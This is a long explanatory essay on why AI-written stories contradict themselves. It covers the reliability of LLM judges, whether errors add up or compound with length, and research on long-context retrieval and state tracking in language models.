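Many studies ask a judge to pick the better of two long texts or to give a mark out of ten. The evidence that these judgements are reliable is weaker than it is for finding contradictions, a task that at least has a right answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of eight model configurations with expert judgements on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other texts, averaging 9,250 tokens. Average accuracy across all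 the models and ways of prompting them was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two texts. The best combination reached 0.67, with the help of reference material. The average for creative writing was 0.58.

The order in which model judges see two texts can change which one they prefer. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two creative pieces in each pair, GPT-5.2 changed its choice in 46.0 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0 per cent, but Kimi-K2.6 did so in only 10.6 per cent. Judges can also give high scores to long, tidily organised answers that lack substance. Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to an answer of about 12,000 tokens that barely addressed the chemistry question, while human experts gave it 5.87.

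Length alone didn't explain the failures. The four strongest judges tended to do worse on longer texts for surveys and one of the two sets of research reports, but not for creative writing. The creative pieces averaged only about 3,500 tokens, so the benchmark can't show how well judges compare novels. It does weaken results such as the *POLARIS* ranking, which put GPT-5.4 above human authors based on one judge's choices between pairs of stories.

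Researchers usually defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with people, which assumes that the human ratings are sound. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers on long-form generation from the main computational linguistics conferences and checked which of 20 basic facts each reported about its human evaluation. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median was 7. Only 29 per cent gave information about payment, and 9 per cent reported statistical measures such as confidence. None calculated beforehand how many samples it needed, and the most common number of raters was three.

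Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however thin, so reporting is probably worse than their figures suggest. An evaluation that leaves out details isn't necessarily bad, but readers can't tell whether it is. Readers can see how weak Li and colleagues' human baseline was because they disclosed the novelists' pay and two-day schedule, which most papers would have left out. Human evaluation is also becoming less common. By the audit's automatic classification, the share of long-form papers using it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics fell from 66 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2025.

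### Contradictions that belong in the story

Some contradictions are deliberate. If Anna had secretly taken the ring back from her brother and the novel reveals this in chapter 35, the ring on her finger in chapter 30 is a clue. Li and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish surprise endings or delayed information from errors, and their detector's instructions show how easily it could mistake one for the other. Their example of a memory contradiction is a character who claims never to have seen a woman he spent time with earlier. In a crime novel that man is probably lying, and the lie may be the point of the chapter. The detector also compares extracted passages in pairs, so it may judge the lie without the passage that explains it.

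Errors of this kind would most affect mysteries, stories with unreliable narrators and other fiction that depends on withholding the truth. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wan and Chen measured how often they occur. Wan and Chen did tell a separate judge, which they built to train a small model, to ignore lies, disputed testimony and dreams. That instruction helps only if the judge can recognise a lie, and the evidence on that, though a little old, is discouraging. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an expert-labelled collection of first-person accounts from fiction and everyday writing, and sorted unreliable narrators into three types that literary scholars use. It tested six models on this classification, some after extra training on the fiction, and reported that the task was very difficult for every method tested.

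## Do errors compound with length or only add up?

Contradiction densities can't be compared across studies, but one study with one judge can show how the density changes as stories grow. If errors only add up, a story ten times as long has ten times as many contradictions, and the density stays level. If errors compound, with a mistake in chapter 5 causing others in chapters 6 and 9, the density rises, and a long enough story becomes incoherent. Both cases call for a lower error rate, but compounding errors also call for a way to stop mistakes from spreading.

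### A constant rate of error

The simplest model has a single number, *r*, the average number of errors per unit of length. Cut a work of length *L* into a large number *n* of tiny pieces, each with a chance *rL*/*n* of containing an error, and suppose that an error in one piece has no effect on the others. The chance that every piece is clean is then

(1 − *rL*/*n*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*rL*)

Here is the result for a writer who makes 0.5 contradictions per 10,000 words:

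| Length in words | Expected contradictions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

This writer is exactly as careful on page 300 as on page 1. A few sampled pages will almost always be clean, even though the whole book will almost always contain a contradiction. Long work can therefore lag short work without any loss of skill. For a 100,000-word novel to have the same 61 per cent chance of containing no contradictions as the 10,000-word story, the writer would have to make errors a tenth as often.

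The result is very sensitive to *r*, which is a problem because judges disagree so much about its value. Li and colleagues measured a density of 0.113 for GPT-5, which would give an 89 per cent chance of a clean 10,000-word story and a 32 per cent chance of a clean novel. Wan and Chen measured 6.65 for GPT-5.6 Luna with a rolling summary, which would leave about one 10,000-word story in 800 clean.

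Perfection is also a harsh standard for fiction, since a novel can still be good with five small slips. The Sherlock Holmes stories remained popular even though Dr Watson's war wound moves from his shoulder to his leg. The formula matters more for an AI agent whose whole task fails if it makes one uncorrected mistake.

### The argument that errors breed errors

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network predicts each word from the correct previous words during training, but from its own previous words when it generates text. Errors can therefore compound, because an early mistake can lead to a situation that did not occur in training, where the network is likely to make more mistakes.

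Scheduled sampling tries to reduce compounding errors by randomly giving the network either the true previous word or its own guess at each step of training, with guesses becoming more frequent as training goes on. On image captions, it raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Part of that gain had little to do with the network's own mistakes, because using random words in place of its guesses also raised the score, to 29.2.

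Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and also found a flaw in the coin-flipping remedy. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The training target for the next word is still "walk", so the network learns to write it twice. They preferred to let the network write whole sentences and reward it for the result, a form of reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, so current models have been trained on their own output, and exposure bias is probably weaker than it was in 2015. Both experiments also used texts of about a sentence, far shorter than a novel.

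Errors can compound in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a theorem from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a program errs with probability *ε* in the situations an expert gets into, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. The bound grows with the square of *T* because a mistake at step *t* may spoil that step and every later one. Summing *ε*(*T* − *t* + 1) over all steps gives roughly *εT*²/2, which is within the bound.

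Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 − [1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1)]/(4*ε*) + 1/2

The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs that each depend on the one before, so that one slip reverses every later answer until a second slip reverses them back. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it gives these figures:

| Steps | Mistakes if errors only add up | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Share of steps that are wrong |
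|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 48% |

The share of wrong steps rises steeply and levels off only near half, where the output is no better than chance. This curve is a recognisable sign that errors are compounding.

The same paper shows when compounding doesn't happen. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and *ε* is the program's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. Then the extra cost is at most *uTε*, which grows only in proportion to the length *T*. How fast the cost grows therefore depends heavily on whether a mistake can be contained. If Anna wears the missing ring in chapter 30 and the ring never comes up again, the novel has one contradiction. If she sells it in chapter 31 and the money pays for the journey that ends the book, the rest of the plot depends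 on a sale that couldn't have happened.

In a well-known argument, the computer scientist Yann LeCun claims that autoregressive models cannot reliably produce arbitrarily long text. He reasons that if each token is wrong with probability *e*, then *n* tokens are all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a 100-token passage has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors, and that chance falls towards zero as the passage gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by LeCun and rejects it.

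But this is the constant-rate model again, with tokens as the unit of length. Errors don't compound in it, because the thousandth token is no more likely to be wrong than the first. Calling the result divergence also assumes that a text which has gone wrong once never recovers. The 1 per cent rate is far too high for contradictions. A rate of 0.5 per 10,000 words is about one per 27,000 tokens, more than 250 times lower.

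Snowballing, which Muru Zhang and colleagues described in 2023, is a better candidate for real compounding in language models. A chatbot gives a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to support it, including some it could have identified as false if asked about them separately. Arbuzov and colleagues accept something similar. On their account, most slips are harmless, but a mistake on an important token shifts the text's meaning, and later tokens then agree with the mistake, so the continuation is fluent but wrong.

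### Three replies

Models can correct themselves. A model that writes private reasoning can catch a mistake before it reaches the reader, and Arbuzov and colleagues treat correction in mid-text as routine. In long stories, though, models rarely use this ability. Wan and Chen's story-writing agent has a tool for fixing errors in any chapter already written, with a limit of three fixes per chapter. In stories of 100,000 words and 40 chapters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it 2.3 times per story on average, and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.1 times. The judge found about seven contradictions in the last 10,000 words alone. Some corrections no doubt happened in the reasoning, before the model submitted a chapter, but many errors remained in the finished stories.

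Arbuzov and colleagues' main reply is that few tokens are decisive. In Anna's station scene, "ring" was decisive and "finger" was not. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they replace LeCun's formula with one that has two error rates:

*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of decisive tokens, and *e*ₙₒₙ, the error rate on the rest, is close to zero. With *n* = 100, *k* = 9 and a 1 per cent error rate on the decisive tokens, the chance of a correct passage is 91 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if all 100 tokens had that error rate.

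That is a big improvement at 100 tokens. But if 9 per cent of tokens are decisive at any length, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, and the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, only more slowly. At 13,000 tokens, about 10,000 words, that chance would be far below one in a thousand.

Reliability avoids exponential decay only if *k*, the number of decisive tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, and that it may even stop growing because a book works within a limited set of facts. If *k* grows with the logarithm of length, reliability falls as a power of length, and if *k* stops growing, reliability stops falling. They admit that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark, so these curves are theoretical. Their main evidence also conflicts with their assumption, because they report that the share of decisive tokens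 is "small and stable", and a stable share means that *k* grows in proportion to *n*.

Wan and Chen's agent provides a rough check on this for fiction. After each chapter, the model lists completed events that aren't in the outline and could affect the later plot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's list averaged 34 events at 10,000 words and 158 at 100,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna's went from 35 to 123. The number of facts to keep consistent grew about 3.5 to 4.6 times while the text grew tenfold. This is slower than the text, as Arbuzov and colleagues hoped, but the number shows no sign of levelling off. Some of the slowdown probably comes from listing events only once per chapter, since the models added roughly three or four events per chapter at every length and the longer stories had longer chapters.

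The third reply concerns the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a program can learn from an expert's recorded behaviour without the square of the length appearing, under certain conditions:

- The program trains with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that is large when the program gave a low probability to what the expert actually did.
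- The same parameters serve every step.
- The program is capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

The loss from imperfect imitation doesn't depend on length if the reward for the whole task has a fixed maximum, but it grows in proportion to length if each step earns its own reward. The proof uses the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. Until the first departure, both face identical situations, so the imitator encounters nothing unfamiliar. After it, the imitator can lose at most the total reward.

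Language models meet the first two conditions, because they train on the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters for every token. The last two are doubtful for fiction. A novelist given the same opening twice would not write the same next page, and for experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length. If no single action can change the outcome much, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Whether a model can represent a good novelist exactly is unknown.

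Their experiments show how much that condition matters. Models trained to imitate a stick figure walking and a player of an old Atari game did no worse on longer runs. A small language model that had to close every open bracket in the right order did get worse with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings need a more complex expert, which makes a condition of the theorem harder to meet. Of all their tasks, closing brackets is the most like writing a novel, which must eventually resolve what it sets up. The theorem shows that errors in imitation don't have to compound with length, but it doesn't establish that they won't in novels.

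### Stories from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Theory doesn't tell us whether errors compound with length or only add up, so this has to be measured. Wan and Chen tested the rolling-summary method over a tenfold range of lengths, with 100 prompts at each length except 100,000 words, which had 50. In this method, a model first plans a fixed outline of the whole story. It then writes one chapter at a time from the outline and a summary of the story so far, and rewrites the summary after each chapter. The earlier chapters themselves never go back into the context window.

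The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words both with and without dropped plot threads, because the judging method overcounts dropped threads in long stories.

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without dropped threads | GPT-5.6 Luna, all | GPT-5.6 Luna, without dropped threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 8.49 | 6.65 | 5.79 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 10.21 | 8.97 | 7.78 |
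| 50,000 | 11.46 | 10.25 | 9.10 | 7.43 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 10.64 | 9.37 | 7.43 |

The density rose by 29 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 41 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna. Two thirds of the rise on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 85 per cent of the rise on GPT-5.6 Luna came before 20,000 words. Excluding dropped threads, the density hardly changed on either model between 20,000 and 100,000 words, and it fell slightly on GPT-5.6 Luna. Wan and Chen estimate that differences below about 0.7 are within the noise for 100 stories, and each step after 20,000 words was smaller than that.

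The early jump may be partly due to how the stories are judged. In a 10,000-word story, the judge examines every chapter, including the opening ones, which have almost nothing before them to contradict. In longer stories, it examines only the closing stretch, where every sentence comes after roughly 10,000 words or more. A rise between the first two rows is therefore likely even if the model writes just as carefully. Wan and Chen's own agent, which keeps a structured record instead of the summary, shows the same early jump on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 6.39 to 8.35.

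Some kinds of error became more common in longer stories. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictory memories rose from 1.18 per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 2.09 in the longest, and confused names rose from 0.39 to 0.75. On GPT-5.6 Luna, contradictory memories rose from 0.53 to 1.35. Violations of the story world's rules became slightly rarer on both models. A general decline in skill should have raised all of these rates, so the pattern looks more like a gradual loss of exact details from the summary.

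One of the 100,000-word stories shows how such a loss spreads. Its plot depends on birth dates, because it concerns a videotape that plants false memories in anyone born after 1990. Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961 in chapter 13. The summary has her "born approximately 1963" by chapter 36, and chapter 38 gives the date as 6 February 1963. Another character, Daniel, has a birthday in March in chapter 2 and in October by the end. The judge found 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, most of them about dates, ages and personal histories.

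This is error accumulation in the strict sense, because a wrong date entered the summary and became input to later chapters. If every such mistake stayed in use, error density should have kept rising as mistakes built up in the summary. It didn't, presumably because characters leave and plots close, so corrupted details drop out of use about as fast as new ones appear.

*ConWriter* tested a lower range of lengths and found that the direction of the change varied by model. Nine models had to write at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words in direct generation, with 20 stories per model at each length. Between the shortest and longest settings, the density fell for seven of the nine, including Grok 4 Fast (1.39 to 0.41) and GPT-5 (0.31 to 0.20). It rose for Qwen3.5-Plus (0.17 to 0.33) and GPT-5.4-nano (0 to 0.08). The paper still treats length as a risk, but not one that reliably predicts the density.

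Multiplying these densities by the average lengths gives only about two errors in GPT-5's 20 short stories and five in its 20 long ones, so any single model's trend is weak evidence. Pooled, the nine models made roughly 36 errors in 180 short stories and 68 in 180 long ones, which is 1.9 times as many errors in 3.6 times as much text. Part of the apparent drop in error density may come from the judge, which had to read each story whole and may have missed more errors in the longer ones.

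### What the curves rule out

Runaway compounding doesn't fit these results. If every contradiction adds a fixed amount *b* to the rate of later ones, the rate at a distance *L* into the story is *r* × exp(*bL*), where *r* is the starting rate. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at two points is then the number of further errors that each error directly causes over the distance between them. For the rolling summary, the stretches the judge examined in the shortest and longest stories are about 90,000 words apart on average. If this effect explains the entire rise, each contradiction directly caused about 0.25 more over that distance on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.34 on GPT-5.6 Luna. A fairer comparison, which starts from the 20,000-word stories, lowers the figures to 0.08 and 0.04. By contrast, Kääriäinen's chain was getting nearly half its outputs wrong after only 1,000 steps.

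A judge that never lists more than about a dozen errors would also produce a flat curve, but Wan and Chen's judge can list more than that. It reported 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words for DOME running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The curves also confirm that some pairs of facts are more likely to clash than others. Sentences in the final 10,000 words of a 100,000-word novel have on average 95,000 words before them, compared with 5,000 for sentences in a 10,000-word story. If every pair carried the same risk, the density of contradictions would be about 19 times as high in the novel's final 10,000 words, but the observed rise was less than half that.

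Flat error curves can't rule out errors that cause more errors for a few pages and then stop. Wan and Chen's 10,000-word rolling-summary stories suggest some bunching. Their error densities on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a standard deviation of 4.3, whereas independent errors at that rate would give about 3, so the variance is twice what the constant-rate model predicts. This is weak evidence that errors cause more errors, because some prompts may be harder than others and the judge sometimes counts one mistake under several headings. Bunching would make novels without contradictions more likely. If a writer's five expected contradictions always came in groups of three, the chance of a novel with none would be 19 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent.

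The fixed outline also limits how far the result extends, because it gives every chapter an uncorrupted account of where the story is going. This allows the kind of recovery that keeps total error proportional to length in Ross and colleagues' second theorem. A 100,000-word story written without an outline might behave quite differently, and so might a long chain of extended video clips.

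## Why is a long context window not enough?

Dr Vale's year of birth changed because a rolling summary had replaced the chapter that gave it. Keeping every chapter in the context window is now possible, since the largest windows hold several novels, but it would not by itself prevent contradictions. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories in a single call, the whole text was in its context window, and Wan and Chen's judge still found several kinds of contradiction.

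A long context window lets a model hold a text, but to use the text, the model must also find the relevant passage, combine passages when no single one settles the question, and identify which version of a fact is current. Suppose Anna gives her brother a ring in chapter 2, he posts a parcel home in chapter 20, and a letter in chapter 22 mentions that the ring was inside. Before Anna can wear the ring in chapter 30, the model has to find the gift in chapter 2, connect the parcel with the letter, and determine that Anna has the ring again.

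### How a model looks back

A language model processes text in layers, or successive rounds of computation. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers representing the token in its context, and every layer revises these vectors. The model uses information from earlier text through attention, the operation that also relates the parts of a video clip to each other.

From the current token's vector, the model computes a query *q*, which works like a search request. For every token so far, including the current one, it also computes a key *k*ᵢ to match against the query and a value *v*ᵢ that holds the information to pass on. Then it takes three steps:

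1. It multiplies the query and each key number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the lists. The result is a score, *s*ᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*, which is high when key and query match well.
2. It turns the scores into weights, *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and uses the total to revise the current vector.

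Researchers usually write the whole operation, for all tokens at once, as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

where softmax is the second step. Because of the division in that step, the weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose that one token carries the fact about Anna's gift and scores higher than *n* other tokens, which all score the same. If its lead is Δ, its weight is exp(Δ)/(exp(Δ) + *n*):

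| Other tokens in the window | Weight on the fact with a lead of 10 | Weight on the fact with a lead of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 77% |

Adding text greatly reduces the attention weight on a weak match but has much less effect on a strong one. Even a strong match, though, loses weight to similar passages. If the novel mentions the ring in 19 other places that match the query equally well, the passage about the gift gets at most 5 per cent of the weight, however high it scores. Real models run many attention operations in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries and keys, and some of them may single out the gift when others don't. The table therefore illustrates how length makes retrieval harder, but it doesn't predict how often a model will fail.

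### Finding one passage

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues tested how a fact's position in the context affects a model's ability to use it. In one test, they placed the document that answered a question at different positions among irrelevant documents. In another, models had to look up one entry in a long list of labelled values. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, and no model used every position equally well. This is a problem for novels because most of their text falls in the middle.

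Models have since become much better at this. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on training models for long inputs, says that models have largely saturated the plain needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they must find one sentence planted in a long text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says the same of frontier models on RULER, a standard set of long-context tests. In a harder test, a long conversation contains eight requests of the same kind, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on those of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent.

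Models can also answer most simple two-step questions, in which one fact leads to the next. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered nearly all the artificial questions of this kind, on texts of up to a million characters.

Failure to find chapter 2 is therefore no longer a credible explanation for why the best models contradict it. But these tests all supply a question that specifies what to look for. When a model writes "Anna turned the ring on her finger", nobody has asked it who has the ring, so it has to realise unprompted that an earlier passage matters for its next word. Wan and Chen's judge, which was instructed to look for contradictions, found nearly all the planted ones even at novel length. The writing models had no such instruction at each sentence, and they kept contradicting themselves. The comparison is rough because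 the planted contradictions were obvious, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing when to look back.

The tests also leave out much of what makes a novel hard to search. *Beyond Reward Engineering* notes that models still rely heavily on matching words, and that their retrieval gets much worse when the relevant facts are numerous and scattered. In a novel, a scene may depend on a sentence that shares no words with it.

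### Combining passages across a book

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a test of how well models read whole novels. Readers of 67 recently published novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. A model had to judge both claims correctly to score, so guessing would get 25 per cent. Because the books were new, models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) lists NoCha among the benchmarks on which models struggled when the evidence was spread across a novel.

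One benchmark has 1,853 questions on 14 older books, and each question depends on two to six chapters that are typically spread across half the book. One question asks which cough recurs in *Black Beauty* and what it comes to mean. The answer is that the horse Ginger coughs in a burning stable, after a hard season of hunting, and finally on a London cab stand, where the cough is a sign of her ruin.

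Two results from this benchmark show the difference between finding evidence in a book and combining it. GPT-5.7 Sol answered each question using the book's text and a list of the relevant chapters, and GPT-6 Astra graded these answers at 91.4 out of 100 on average. A much cheaper system had to find the evidence itself by searching the book and passing a few passages or summaries to a small model, gpt-5-mini. A judge model found that 17.1 per cent of this system's 1,119 answers contradicted the reference or were about something else. In 36 per cent of those failures, the retrieved material included no passage from any of the chapters needed. The failure rate was 23 per cent for questions that require linking an early detail to its later payoff, as with Anna's ring, and 10 to 11 per cent for questions about how something develops across the book.

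A strong model can connect distant chapters very well once the relevant ones are identified. But the books are famous, and many of their plots were probably in GPT-5.7 Sol's training data.

For Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, the question was what makes one long text harder than another of the same length. They collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, gave them to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models, and measured three properties of each question:

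- Scope is the share of the text that the answer depends on. The median was only 0.66 per cent.
- Dispersion is how much of the irrelevant text lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Looking up the release years of two films is one step, because a reader can do both at once, and comparing the years is a second.

With the other factors held constant, questions at the 75th percentile of scope scored 2.1 points lower than those at the 25th. The same comparison showed a drop of 1.7 points for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Greater length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.1 when it was close together. Qin and colleagues call the decline on dispersed evidence sharp, but the two declines differ by only 0.9 points, which doesn't justify the word. The demands did add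 up, though, and questions high on both scope and dispersion scored 6.5 points below those low on both.

Scores drop more when each step of a search depends on the last. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of links between points in a network. In one version the model names the points that link directly to a given point, and in another it follows links outwards from a starting point for several steps. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 test results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct links with a million tokens of context, but 79.4 on the longer searches, compared with 91.1 on those searches with 256,000 tokens. Both versions had the same length of text at a million tokens, so the extra difficulty came from the chain of steps.

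Counting and classifying across a whole text also remains hard. *Oolong* (2025) found that frontier models did poorly at this kind of aggregation, and in October 2026 *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described *Oolong*'s synthetic half as having room for improvement. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of one novel. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder.

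### A key that changes hands

Weaker models sometimes fail to identify the current version of a fact even when it is simply the latest one. In a conversation reproduced in *When Context Changes* (2026), a user says that they learn best visually, later changes this to reading, and much later remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer applies. Asked for the user's most recent update, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual", and GPT-4o answered "reading". The obsolete word was nearer the end of the conversation than the correct one. The same problem often arises in novels, because characters recall things that are no longer true.

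State tracking is harder when a change doesn't name its own result. Consider a 30-chapter novel in which four characters own identical bags:

| Chapter | What the text says | Who has the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Marta locks the house and drops the key into her bag. | Marta |
| 7 | Marta and Ben pick up each other's bags. | Ben |
| 15 | Ben and Clara take each other's bags off the train. | Clara |
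| 21 | Marta and David swap bags. | Clara |
| 27 | Clara and David swap bags. | David |
| 30 | The four arrive at the locked house. | David |

The word "key" appears only in chapter 2, beside Marta's name, so a search for it gives the wrong person. The latest swap, between Clara and David, helps only a reader who knows that Clara had the key beforehand. A reader who missed chapter 15 would conclude that Ben can open the door. The order of the swaps also matters, because Ben would end up with the key if chapters 7 and 15 changed places. If each chapter had stated who gave the key to whom, the last such sentence would have been enough.

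When a model computes its next token in one pass, it has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. To follow the key one swap at a time, the model must work out that Ben has the key before it can use chapter 15, so each relevant swap takes at least one layer.

A faster method is to merge the swaps in pairs. The model can merge chapters 7 and 15 into one rearrangement, in which whatever Marta had goes to Clara, and at the same time merge chapters 21 and 27 into another, in which whatever Clara had goes to David. Then it merges the two results. Four swaps take two rounds, 30 take five and 1,000 take ten. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on problems like this and found that the models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles this merging, and the other first rules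 out some answers by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

Even so, the number of rounds keeps rising with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) sets out the formal version. Most current language models are transformers, networks built around attention. Under a standard conjecture in the theory of computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot track rearrangements of five items over inputs of every length. The proof needs at least five items because a fixed-depth shortcut exists for four, so it does not cover Marta and her three friends.

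The theorem is a poor explanation for mistakes in actual novels. It concerns texts of unlimited length, and Lee points out that it doesn't establish why models fail on short ones. Ten rounds of merging should fit easily into a model with dozens of layers, but models fail much earlier than that.

### What the tracking experiments found

Much of the research uses a task that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed and moved between boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In early tests, models could do this only to a limited extent.

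Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the models as they did this, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal numbers. If CodeLlama-13B kept a running record of the boxes, a probe at the end of the text should have been able to locate every object. For objects the text had mentioned, those probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time. Probes for the contents of the box in the question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time. The model apparently keeps no running record, and gathers the relevant facts once the question is clear.

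Tang and colleagues also found that these models handle removal by marking the object as removed, regardless of which box it left, and used this to predict errors. In one test the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. When an object was removed from one box and later put into another, CodeLlama-13B failed to account for the second move 62 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 1 per cent. Both models are old and answered without written reasoning.

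The limits may come partly from the design of transformers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the rearrangement problem into code that prints the state from time to time. Transformers still failed at it, while some linear recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, did very well.

Written reasoning helps far more than any small increase in size. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B for the order of five items after two rearrangements. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. When it could write out intermediate steps, it was right in 96 of 100, and it got every case right at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. Each written token gets a fresh pass through all the layers, and the text records the state after each event, so the model only has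 to make one update at a time. Accuracy still fell on longer sequences, with 6 of 8 fully correct at 128 rearrangements and 1 of 4 at 256.

Lee then gave frontier models a longer version in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, with each swap on its own numbered line. The models were allowed to reason but not to run code, and had to give the final room of all five people.

| Model | Documents fully correct, out of 5 |
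|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

With only five documents, a difference of one means little. In one of them, everyone ended where they had started, so a model could get it right without tracking anything. But the three best models followed 1,000 updates without an error, far more changes than any one object goes through in most plots. When Lee had models only list who swapped on each line and used an ordinary program to apply the swaps, the four lowest-scoring models in the table all solved every document, so the other models' failures didn't come from misreading the lines.

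Events in a novel aren't listed on numbered lines, and in ordinary prose, noticing that something has changed can be as hard as working out the consequences. Lee also tested a small model on 500 free-form comments from issue trackers, which software teams use to log problems. Even after further training, the model picked out the recorded value 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent for a method that used only how often each value occurred in the training projects.

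### What it costs to keep everything

Tracking by written reasoning is slow and expensive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens to follow the 1,000 swaps, or about 28 per swap. That took more than two minutes and cost 33 cents, to track one fact about each of five people. A novelist also has to keep track of possessions, injuries, secrets and promises.

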